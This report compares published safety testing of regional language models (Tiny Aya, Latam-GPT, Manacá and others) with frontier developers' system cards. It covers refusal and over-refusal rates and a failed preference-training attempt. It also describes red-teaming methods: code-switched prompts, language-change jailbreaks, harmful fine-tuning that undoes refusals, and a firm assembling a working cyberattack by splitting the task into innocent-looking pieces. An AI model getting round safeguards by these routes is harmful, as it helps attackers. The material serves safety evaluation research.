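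Tiny Aya has a clearer safety plan. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3.35B-parameter base model, trained on 70 languages, and four chat models built from it. Global is the general version, Earth is meant for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

Much of Tiny Aya's safety comes from how the team made its training answers. For many prompts, three larger models (Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command A) each wrote an answer. Command A, instructed to write only safe and helpful text, then combined the best parts into one answer, which Tiny Aya trained on. Similar to the 2024 method, a teacher with safety instructions writes what the student learns, but here it does so for ordinary requests as well as harmful ones.

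Salamanca and colleagues found that the Tiny Aya models were safest in languages with their own fine-tuning data. To answer safely in Swahili, for example, the models needed training on safe answers in Swahili. Developers therefore can't assume that refusals learned in English will carry over to other languages.

Preference training played a much smaller part. The team used a short stage to teach Tiny Aya Global its name and its list of languages while preserving its safety. They kept it short so that the model would retain its earlier training and be easy for other developers to adapt. The model card copied by rita-cohere makes a broader claim, that SFT and preference training align the model with human preferences for "helpfulness and safety". It lists weaknesses in reasoning, facts and rarer languages but has no safety scores or warning.

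Tuning a model for one region could weaken its safety elsewhere, so the team then merged each regional model with the global one. They tried several ways of combining the weights and chose the version that performed best in the region's languages without becoming less safe. Merging made every regional model safer across languages.

The report's safety tests don't include the lab's own Aya Red-teaming dataset, which would have been a natural way to check whether Tiny Aya handles local harms better than Aya 23 did.

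### Tiny Aya's safety scores

The first two columns of scores come from MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. The last two come from XSTest, the English test that the Jais 3 team also used.

| Model | Safe answers, mean | Safe answers, worst language | Unsafe prompts not refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 91.1% | 87.0% | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 87.8% | 77.5% | 19.0% | 10.4% |
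| Tiny Aya Fire | 90.0% | 78.1% | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Tiny Aya Water | 89.7% | 82.9% | 19.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.7% | 79.9% | 44.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.8% | 1.6% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.6% | 53.7% | 35.5% | 2.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 71.0% | 1.2% |

Tiny Aya Global did best on MultiJail by both measures, but Command A was the judge. Tiny Aya had been trained on answers that Command A rated safe, so it had an advantage if Command A fails to recognize some unsafe answers. The team chose this judge because it reflects Cohere's safety priorities. A second judge from another company would have made the result much more convincing.

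Qwen3's score of 1.6% also reflects mostly invalid answers rather than unsafe ones. In Swahili, 91% of its answers were invalid and only 7% were unsafe, which makes it useless to Swahili speakers but not especially dangerous. Tiny Aya answered safely 94% of the time in Swahili, so its unsafe rate was at most 6%, about the same as Qwen3's, but it was also useful in the language. Ministral was the model with a serious safety problem, with 37% of its answers unsafe.

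The XSTest results are stronger evidence that Tiny Aya is more cautious, at least in English. Tiny Aya failed to refuse 15.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 44.0% for Gemma, though some of the answers to those prompts may have been safe. It also refused 10.4% of harmless prompts, almost three times Gemma's rate. Salamanca and colleagues call Tiny Aya "slightly more prone" to over-refusal, which understates the difference. They published no over-refusal rate for any language other than English.

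Earth's worst score was below Gemma's, even after merging. This may be partly because Earth's regional training left out South Asian and most East Asian languages. A developer who picks a regional model for better translation could give up some safety in other languages.

At least one Tiny Aya model relies on a system prompt as well as its weights for safety. Cohere Labs' *tiny-aya-en-thinker*, the card for a reasoning version, includes this prompt, which the software adds automatically. The prompt puts the model in a "contextual safety mode", in which it refuses child sexual abuse material and may discuss violence, hate or sex, but not in ways that could lead to harm. Users of Jais 2 have to add a safety prompt themselves, so including one by default is sensible, though anyone who runs the Tiny Aya model can remove it. The card includes no test of how well the prompt works or whether English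 instructions are enough for a user writing in Yoruba.

Tiny Aya can run on a phone without an internet connection, where Cohere can't add a filter or watch for misuse. Cohere's company-wide framework (2025) distinguishes the risks of business AI from those of smartphone assistants.

### Community tests of Tiny Aya

After Tiny Aya's release, Cohere Labs invited volunteers to study it with mentors from Cohere. One team of seven took up Cohere Labs' earlier invitation, on the Aya 101 model card, to red-team. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes how the team tested Tiny Aya by training it further on harmful examples and by prompting it with sentences that switch between languages, as many bilingual people do.

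They wrote new prompts based on recent news, so that the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. The prompts covered seven kinds of harm, including cybercrime, fraud and hate speech, in mixtures of English with Hindi or Romanian. Native and near-native speakers checked the prompts, and a judge model sorted the answers.

Tiny Aya sometimes replied in the wrong language, translated the request instead of answering it, or wrote nonsense, so the judge had a third label, "confused", besides refusal and harm. Before any harmful training, Tiny Aya Global refused 66% of the harmful mixed-language prompts and gave confused answers to about 30%. A test with only two labels would have counted the confused answers as safe, for a safety score of 96%.

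That is the project's most useful finding, because a model's confusion isn't a dependable safeguard. As models get better at mixed languages, they will understand more of these prompts, and nobody yet knows whether they will refuse them. Annotators for Aya 101 already had a label for harmless nonsense in 2024, and Tiny Aya's builders separated invalid answers from unsafe ones, but mixed-language prompts seem to make such answers much more common.

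With one training setting, Tiny Aya's rate of harmful answers rose sharply after as few as 50 harmful examples, while with another it stayed lower. After harmful training in English, about 44–45% of answers were confused. The team warns that such results depend heavily on the settings, so a single experiment can make a model look fragile or sturdy. They also had little computing power and haven't finished the work. Their post doesn't give the number of prompts or the harm rates behind the chart, and they didn't run the same test on rival models. The results show that Tiny Aya's safety training can be undone, which is true of open-weight models generally, but not that Tiny Aya is easier to break than others.

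In the second project, six researchers studied whether unsafe behaviour learned in one language appears in another. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes the work briefly and gives no figures. The researchers looked for directions, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that go with misaligned behaviour. They found evidence that some of these directions carry over between languages, much more strongly for some pairs than for others. If so, someone could damage a model's safety in Hausa by training it badly in English, and a repair in one language might also help in another. As of July 2026, the team had submitted a paper to a conference but hadn't made it public.

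Neither project was independent of Cohere. The first team used Cohere's API credits and met regularly with a mentor from the company. The second team's mentor, Daniel D'souza, co-wrote the Aya 101 and Tiny Aya papers. The first team still published an unflattering result on Cohere's site, which counts in its favour.

Teams outside Cohere have also tested Aya, but the two tests covered earlier in this report provide little evidence about its safety. Singapore's 2024 bias challenge included Aya 23 8B but published no results by model, and the Jais 2 team's figures for the same model are uncertain because of an apparent labelling mix-up.

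## What did African and Latin American builders publish?

The most detailed safety report from either region covers one of the smallest models, Brazil's Manacá-1B-Instruct-2. Its builders described three failed attempts at safety training and the one that worked. Latam-GPT, about 40 times as large and much better known, was released with advice for developers but no safety scores. For African languages, researchers have published useful tests in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, but all the models they tested came from other continents.

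### What Latam-GPT's card leaves to its users

CENIA, the Chilean research centre that leads the Latam-GPT project, built the model from the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, according to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face. Meta trained refusals into its separate chat version, so Latam-GPT probably inherited few of them, and most of its safety behaviour would have to come from CENIA's own training.

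Latam-GPT's model card lists only two training stages: continued pre-training on regional text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for instructions, conversation and language tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and English. It doesn't mention preference training, refusal examples or safety tests. The model may still have learned to refuse some requests, because builders often fine-tune on answers from other chat models, which can include refusals, but the card doesn't give the source of the SFT examples.

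CENIA's model card for Latam-GPT has a section on responsibility and safety, which leaves most of the work to whoever deploys the model. CENIA wants developers to set their own usage policies and filters, test the model in their own field and watch for misuse. It also warns against using Latam-GPT in areas such as health, education or justice "without additional controls". This advice is sound and more specific than AI Singapore's warning about SEA-LION. But AI Singapore states that it hasn't aligned its models for safety, whereas readers of CENIA's card can't tell whether anyone tried to make Latam-GPT refuse anything. The system prompt in the card's sample code instructs the model to be helpful, clear and precise, and doesn't mention harm.

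The card promises a technical report, which could fill these gaps. In June 2026 the researcher vgaraujov noted in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* that the weights had been released without benchmark results and that the report hadn't appeared. By early December, one search each of preprints, news coverage and the wider web had found no report, though it may exist. In July, LatamGPT's Hugging Face page listed only two models, the 70B chat model and a small text classifier called a perplexity estimator. Judging by its name, the classifier measures how predictable a text is and isn't a guard model.

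The June test covered knowledge and reasoning, not safety. Latam-GPT answered 39.5% of questions about Latin American culture correctly, against 37.6% for Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, but scored 45.8 against Llama's 61.5 on general academic questions in Spanish. A safety test could compare the same two models. Both were trained from the same base model, so differences in their refusals would show how CENIA's training compares with Meta's.

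CENIA gives no reason for leaving out safety results. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) put the project's small budget at US$550,000, mostly from the Development Bank of Latin America and CENIA itself. That could explain the lack of a large red-teaming exercise, but running a few thousand harmful prompts through a finished model costs very little compared with training it.

The results will soon matter more because CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies in education, health and public services, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). CENIA lists education and health among the areas that need extra controls. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give CENIA technical help and US$250,000 in cloud credits, to last until February 2027.

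### Manacá and the preference training that changed nothing

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a 1.7B-parameter model that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing trained from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 291,223 examples, the model refused only about 1–3% of harmful prompts.

The team first tried to fix this with DPO, twice on an earlier Manacá model and once on this one. The second attempt is the most instructive. The team paired good refusals with the harmful answers that the model itself had given. During DPO, the training software tracks a reward for each answer and the margin between the two:

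reward = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

margin = reward for the refusal − reward for the harmful answer

The team set β to 0.1, and the margin reached 1.03. Training had made the refusal about 30,000 times (*e*^(1.03/0.1)) more likely, relative to the harmful answer, than before. The refusal also received the higher reward in nearly every training pair. But when the model generated its own responses to 16 new harmful prompts, it refused none of them.

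This is possible because DPO compares two complete answers, while the model writes one token at a time. If the refusal starts out a million times less likely than the harmful answer, a 30,000-fold gain still leaves it about 33 times less likely. As long as the most likely first token belongs to a compliant answer, the model won't refuse. Menezes and colleagues advise builders to check what the model writes before trusting DPO's training figures.

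Too little data may have contributed to the failures, but the third attempt drew on a public collection of about 28,400 pairs and also failed. DPO did work in GovTech's Singlish study, though it also made the model refuse many harmless requests.

### The training that worked

Manacá learned to refuse through SFT, using a method from LLM-jp, a Japanese project for open language models. The final training mix had 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests and 1,700 ordinary examples. That is only about 3,500 examples, which a small team could realistically produce. It took three versions to get the mix right:

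| Version | Ordinary examples in the mix | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 10.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 48.3% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The model refused half of the harmless prompts when it had few ordinary examples. Adding more ordinary examples greatly reduced these refusals, but v3 still refused to assist some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. For v4, the team nearly doubled the number of helpful examples and repeated the ones about crises.

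The team then trained six more models, changing only the share of ordinary examples. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The models with shares up to 30% refused every harmful prompt, and those with higher shares refused slightly fewer. The team recommends a share of about 40%. The fall in over-refusal is large enough to take seriously, but the best share is much less certain, because the rise at 60% was only two extra refusals. Menezes and colleagues also treat the result as exploratory.

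For the final comparison, they used 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Manacá 1B, v4 | 97.2% | 9.2% |
| TeenyTinyLlama 460M | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Tucano 1.1B | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| Tucano 2.4B | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| Tucano 2 1.5B, built on Qwen3 | 70.6% | 9.2% |

Manacá's lead is far too large to be chance. The 95% interval for its refusal rate starts at 94.1%, while the interval for the next-highest model ends at 76.3%. The three weakest models refused harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates, so they seem to have barely distinguished between the two. Tucano 2.4B refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

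The size of the lead is less certain. The team counted refusals with an automatic rule, which missed some that used unexpected wording. When the team read the six Manacá answers that the rule hadn't counted, four turned out to be refusals and one was a real failure. The paper doesn't explain the sixth. The team describes this check only for its own model, so the other models may also have refused more often than the table shows. The team also wrote both the test and the training data, so Manacá might do worse on someone else's prompts.

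Manacá is unusually sensitive to how a developer formats a prompt. It is built for prompts that open with one fixed Portuguese introduction, and in three common chat formats, versions from before the safety tuning gave answers unrelated to the question. The download has no built-in chat format, so a developer who relies on standard software gets the wrong format by default. Menezes and colleagues don't report whether the model still refuses harmful requests when the format is wrong, so an operator should check this first.

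They also found a fault in their own grading. On a separate test of answer quality, the judge model, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety prompts, regardless of how Manacá or its rivals answered. The published averages left out those prompts without any indication, as did eight earlier sets of results. The team wanted to check its scores with a judge model from another company but didn't have the API budget.

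The Tucano models are for Portuguese but not from Brazil. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues developed the second generation at the University of Bonn with German public money and described it in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026). They also released the preference pairs that the Manacá team used in its third DPO attempt. Their Qwen-based model started from a pre-trained version of Qwen3 rather than a chat version, so its fairly high refusal rate probably comes more from their own later training than from Alibaba's safety tuning.

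### Two Brazilian models in an outside test

Until recently, few benchmarks existed for Portuguese models. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), a Portuguese leaderboard published in March, translated the 939 English prompts of Do-Not-Answer because its team knew of no Portuguese benchmark for a model's safeguards. The translation is in European Portuguese, so it doesn't test Brazilian wording.

Later in the year, Silva and Westphall, in *Além da Distância Linguística*, tested two models specialized in Portuguese, the open-weight Sagui-7B and the closed Sabiá-3. They translated about 310 harmful prompts into 13 languages and sent each one as a single message. They call these attacks jailbreaks, but the only technique was changing the language, so the Portuguese prompts were just direct requests.

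| Model | Portuguese ASR | English ASR | Swahili ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B | 92% | 98% | 9% |
| Sabiá-3 | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison | 10% | 3% | 39% |

Sagui's 92% is one of the worst results for any regional model. The judge scored answers from 0 to 1 for how much useful harmful content they contained, and any score above zero counted as a success. Despite this low threshold, most of the successes weren't trivial. Outside Portuguese, Sagui's successful answers averaged about 0.6.

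Silva and Westphall chose Sagui as the weaker model because it was older or had less documented safety training. The comparison doesn't show that closed models are safer in general, because Sabiá-3 also differs from Sagui in its training and probably its size, and its operator may have put a filter in front of it.

Across eight specialized models from four countries, attacks worked more often in languages that a model read well, and this link was especially strong for Sagui. The researchers had expected attacks to work better in languages further from the one a model specializes in, but they found no such pattern. Sagui rarely refuses, so attacks on it are limited mainly by what it can understand, which explains their low success rate in Swahili. Sabiá-3, by contrast, refused nearly everything in Portuguese but did so much less reliably in Swahili, where it may have understood the request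 without recognizing it as one to refuse. The Swahili figures are rough because the translations were automatic and no person checked the doubtful ones.

### LatAm-RT

LatAm-RT is a red-teaming benchmark for Latin American Spanish. AlphaNeural's listing describes 284 prompts in four risk areas, including fraud and political harm, written at three levels of cultural detail. In an invented example, the first level might ask for a generic scam message, the second for one set in Chile, and the third for one that imitates a particular Chilean institution in local slang. A model that refuses the first request but answers the third can recognize a familiar kind of request but not its local form.

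This design varies the local detail in prompts, so it could measure the effect of that detail, which most translated tests can't do. But the 284 prompts are spread over 12 combinations of level and risk, with only about 24 in each, so one answer could change a combination's result by about four percentage points.

The dataset belongs to a Hugging Face account called Latam26. The listing doesn't name the people who made the dataset or the models they tested, and searches found no accompanying paper. It is therefore unknown whether anyone has run LatAm-RT on Latam-GPT, the obvious first candidate.

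### African models

This report has much less on African builders. It discusses no paper or model card for South Africa's InkubaLM, Nigeria's N-ATLaS, Kenya's UlizaLlama or any other model built in sub-Saharan Africa. These models are therefore "not checked" on every point: whether the release is a base or a chat model, what safety training and tests its builder disclosed, and what limits or reasons the builder gave. Outside testers did cover Egypt's Karnak 1, but in Arabic.

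The gap matters for UlizaLlama, which provides health services to Swahili-speaking expectant mothers, according to the Buenos Aires Times. The main danger is that it gives wrong medical advice in answer to an ordinary question, which a refusal test wouldn't detect.

### Red-teaming in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on African languages in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026). They tested five global models and Aya 101 on 400 harmful prompts. They wrote 228 of the prompts about Nigerian situations, such as election rumours on WhatsApp, and adapted the rest from English tests by adding local institutions and ethnic groups. A native speaker translated the prompts into Nigerian Pidgin, and a Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation into Yoruba.

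Two native speakers per language graded a 30% sample of the answers, or about 120 per model in each language. They judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the prompt. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement (*Pₒ*) with the agreement expected by chance (*Pₑ*):

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The lowest score was 0.64, which is respectable for judgements like these.

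| Model | ASR, English | ASR, Pidgin | ASR, Yoruba | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 47% | 1% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 69% | 55% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 21% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 34% | 1% | 8% |

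GPT-4o mini had the most worrying result in Yoruba. It understood most of the prompts, almost never refused, and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. Qwen3's 1% rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of safety because it understood only 8% of the prompts. Gemini was the only model that both understood Yoruba and regularly refused in it.

Aya 101 seems much safer in Yoruba than in English, but dividing its attack success rate by its comprehension rate removes the difference:

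English: 60 / 68 = 88%

Pidgin: 48 / 52 = 92%

Yoruba: 25 / 28 = 89%

In all three languages, Aya gave harmful answers to about nine in ten of the prompts it understood. Cohere's researchers had found almost the same rate in 2024 for the version without safety training, which supports the view that people download that version. The nine-in-ten figure assumes that Aya understood every prompt it answered harmfully. That isn't always true, since Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%. It sometimes repeated the prompt, and graders may have counted a repeated insult as harmful.

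The graders also scored GPT-4o mini as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. The model refused 47% of them, so the graders may have marked many of its short refusals as showing no understanding. That would hardly affect the Yoruba comprehension scores, because most models refused almost no prompts in Yoruba.

In Pidgin, the models did worst on cultural stereotypes, giving harmful answers to 44% of the prompts. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so most models understood it far better than Yoruba. Four of the six still gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English, which is better evidence that refusals learned in English don't fully carry over.

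Anyanwu and colleagues blame limited money and computing power for the small number of models. They would like to add more African-language models, as well as the languages Hausa and Igbo.

### Which tests covered regional models?

Anyanwu and colleagues also describe two earlier tests. UbuntuGuard checks whether models apply a written safety policy in ten African languages. One model's F1 score fell from 36.94 in English to 1.41 in an African language. LSR measures how refusals change in West African languages, but it covers only one model and counts refusals automatically.

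| Test | African languages | Regional models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anyanwu and colleagues, 2026 | Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin | Aya 101 |
| Cohere's test of Aya 101, 2024 | Zulu, among others | Aya 101 |
| Cohere's test of Tiny Aya, 2026 | Swahili | Tiny Aya |
| Silva and Westphall, 2026 | Swahili | None built for African languages |
| UbuntuGuard, 2026 | Ten, including Yoruba and Igbo | Not checked |
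| LSR, 2026 | West African languages | Not checked |
| Other tests in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Zulu | Not checked | Not checked |

Someone who wanted to test InkubaLM or N-ATLaS could build on prompts others have collected. The Amplify Initiative has gathered 8,091 adversarial prompts from 155 experts in seven languages, including Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin. Anyanwu and colleagues also plan to release their prompts with the human grades. Finding people to grade the answers may be harder, since Anyanwu's team had only two graders per language and considers automatic judges too unreliable in Yoruba and Pidgin to replace them.

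## How do these disclosures compare with those of frontier developers?

Frontier developers publish far more than regional builders about attacks on their models, outside testing and dangerous capabilities. The gap is much smaller for results across languages, where regional builders sometimes disclose more. For example, Cohere's report on Tiny Aya gives a score for the worst-performing of ten languages, while Anthropic's September 2026 system card combines seven languages into one figure.

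The newest frontier models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Most of the detail here comes from the cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and from Google's documents on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which are all slightly older. Anthropic's format, at least, changes slowly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's newest card, lists much the same main sections as the September card.

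### What Anthropic tests before a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, while Jais 2 has about nine pages on safety. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer pair.

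Anthropic runs its refusal tests on its own prompts, which cover 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It measures over-refusal with a matching set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. It tests most models twice, first with no system prompt and then with the one it uses on claude.ai, its chat service.

| Model | Safe answers, no system prompt | Safe answers, claude.ai prompt | Harmless prompts refused, no system prompt | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai prompt |
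|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Without a system prompt, the new model did worse than the three older ones. Anthropic attributed most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give a dose for an injection but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted such answers as failures, even though many discouraged drug use, because it grades strictly to catch more kinds of mistake.

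The claude.ai prompt cut Fable 5.1's unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a reduction of 91%. It cut Opus 5's by 60%, close to the 63% reduction that a safety prompt achieved for Jais 2 70B. Anthropic also published how much the prompt increased refusals of harmless prompts, which the Jais 2 team did not. Measuring this only requires running the harmless prompts a second time.

These over-refusal rates are so low that the test barely separates the models any more, and harder prompts would probably be more informative. Outsiders can't repeat the test unless Anthropic shares the prompts, but anyone can run XSTest, the public test that Cohere used for Tiny Aya.

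Anthropic tests longer conversations too. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. In the child safety tests, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of conversations without a system prompt and 100% with the claude.ai prompt. A new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and counts even partial help towards a harmful result as a failure. Having one model play the attacker is fairly cheap, so the Jais 2 team could have run such tests too.

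All these scores exclude the real-time classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so users of the hosted model get more protection than the scores reflect.

### How outsiders attack the models

Anthropic hired outside firms to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it produced one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a less capable model supply the critical parts.

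A second firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve good or bad purposes. Only two questions, both dual-use, yielded useful information.

Anthropic also runs its own automated attacker. It can call the model up to 400 times, detects when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts. The test also checks whether the attack worked, so an answer that looks impressive but is useless doesn't count.

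These results all concern cybersecurity, and Anthropic doesn't report the language of the attacks. They provide little evidence about whether someone writing in Arabic could persuade the model to help with fraud.

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing, along with new rounds of automated red-teaming. It also reran jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing. Regional builders could easily do the same, since it needs only a saved list of prompts. Rerunning old jailbreaks might have alerted QCRI to the kind of decline that outside testers later found between Fanar 1 and Fanar 2.

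OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. This measure would be harder for developers of open models to copy, because they don't know who is using a downloaded model.

OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. It reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

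### How independent are the outside testers?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and got some further information from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR (2026) discloses at the top of the page that METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

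METR later gained access to much more internal information, and it refers readers to the resulting assessment for its broader view. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in that assessment that AI research inside Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times as fast.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz's list of the card's sections shows that the UK's AI Security Institute also tested Claude 5.2.

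None of the regional builders in this comparison describes anything similar. Other groups tested their models mostly after release, and several of these tests involved people with ties to the builder, as with ASAS and ALLaM or SEA-SafeguardBench and SEA-LION. Anthropic also had ties to Fable's testers, since it contracted the firms that attacked the model and ran most of the tests in the model's card itself. But METR states the terms of its access before its findings. The ASAS paper has no similar note, which could have been a single sentence.

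### What dangerous-capability tests add

Dangerous-capability tests, unlike refusal tests, measure how much a model could help someone trying to do serious damage. Developers sometimes run them on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without safeguards, so that refusals don't obscure what it can do. Anthropic did this to test whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns by itself.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the second could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the first but not the second, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

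Such judgements take many hours of work. For Mythos 5.2, people tried demanding scientific tasks with the model's help. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it, as did 14 of 16 in one about rare earths. If all 32 people used their full 16 hours, the tasks took 512 hours of participants' time, not counting grading.

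Frontier developers' disclosures are also less conclusive than they look. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that its model stays below the second biology threshold, but complains that outsiders cannot tell what result would have crossed it. He argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by intuition. In its dangerous-capability report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind likewise calls its estimates of possible harm highly uncertain because they have little historical data behind them.

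Regional developers have no substitute for frontier developers' dangerous-capability testing. Egypt's Karnak 1 did very badly on SalamahBench's weapons prompts, but nobody has reported whether its answers would help a competent person or were confident but wrong.

### The disclosures side by side

In the table, "none described" means that the documents discussed in this report mention no such work, though the developer may have done it without publishing it. "Not checked" means that the developer may or may not have disclosed such work.

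| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Jais 2 | Fanar-27B | SEA-LION v4.5 and v4.8 | Tiny Aya | Latam-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or safe-answer test | Yes | Yes | Not checked | Yes | Yes | None described | Yes | None described |
| Over-refusal test | Yes | Yes | Not checked | None described | Yes | None described | English only | None described |
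| Safety results by language | Seven languages, pooled | Not checked | Not checked | Arabic only | Language not given | Seven, for recognizing harm only | Ten languages | None described |
| Human red-teaming | Yes, with hours and prompt counts | Yes | Not checked | None described | None described | v4.5 card states no adversarial testing | None described | None described |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research | Yes, including cyber | Yes, in a separate report | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |
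| Outside testers before release | METR and three firms | Yes, names not checked | Not checked | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Comparison with base model before adaptation | Own model; compared with earlier Claudes | Own model; compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Own model; not checked | Trained from scratch; compared with older Jais | Google's chat version of Gemma 3 | Nemotron, for recognizing harm only | Own base model | None described |

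The row on human red-teaming shows the largest difference between regional and frontier developers. None of the five regional developers reports how long people spent attacking its model, how many prompts they sent or how often they succeeded. AI Singapore's plain statement about SEA-LION v4.5 is at least more useful to a developer than no statement.

For adapted models, the last row matters most. Frontier developers train their own base models, so they compare each release with its predecessor. Someone adapting Gemma or Llama needs a comparison with the original model. QCRI's comparison of Fanar-27B with Gemma 3 comes closest to this, and it revealed strengths and weaknesses that an overall score for Fanar alone would have hidden.

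Regional builders disclose more on one subject that the table leaves out, which is how they did their safety training. The Jais 2 team published the size of its two safety datasets and the instructions behind one of them. Üstün and colleagues described the recipe for Aya Safe in enough detail to copy, and the builders of Brazil's Manacá described three failed attempts. Anthropic's summary of training mentions rigorous fine-tuning towards the values in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but doesn't give the number of safety examples or the mix of languages. A small team that wants to teach a model to refuse would learn much more from Manacá's paper than from Anthropic's summary.

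### Has the language gap closed?

A 2025 survey of 24 leading models with published reports found that 20 supported many languages, but that developers had reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five. The 2026 documents discussed here supply some of the missing reporting, mainly on testing and mainly for widely spoken languages.

The seven languages in Anthropic's refusal tests include Arabic, the main language of the Gulf models, as well as Hindi and French, which are useful for comparison with Aya. They include no Southeast Asian language and no sub-Saharan African language such as Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba. Spanish and Portuguese are also missing, which is surprising given how many people speak them and how much text is available, so the tests provide no direct evidence for Latin American users.

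The pooled score hides differences even among the languages on the list. Suppose each of the seven had the same number of prompts. In the extreme case where every failure without a system prompt came from Arabic, Arabic's unsafe rate would be:

5.33% × 7 = 37.3%

That is very unlikely, but the published figure doesn't exclude it. With the claude.ai prompt, the same calculation gives 0.47% × 7 = 3.3%, so on that assumption no language could have done very badly. The pooled figure is therefore much more reassuring about the chat service than about the model developers use without a system prompt.

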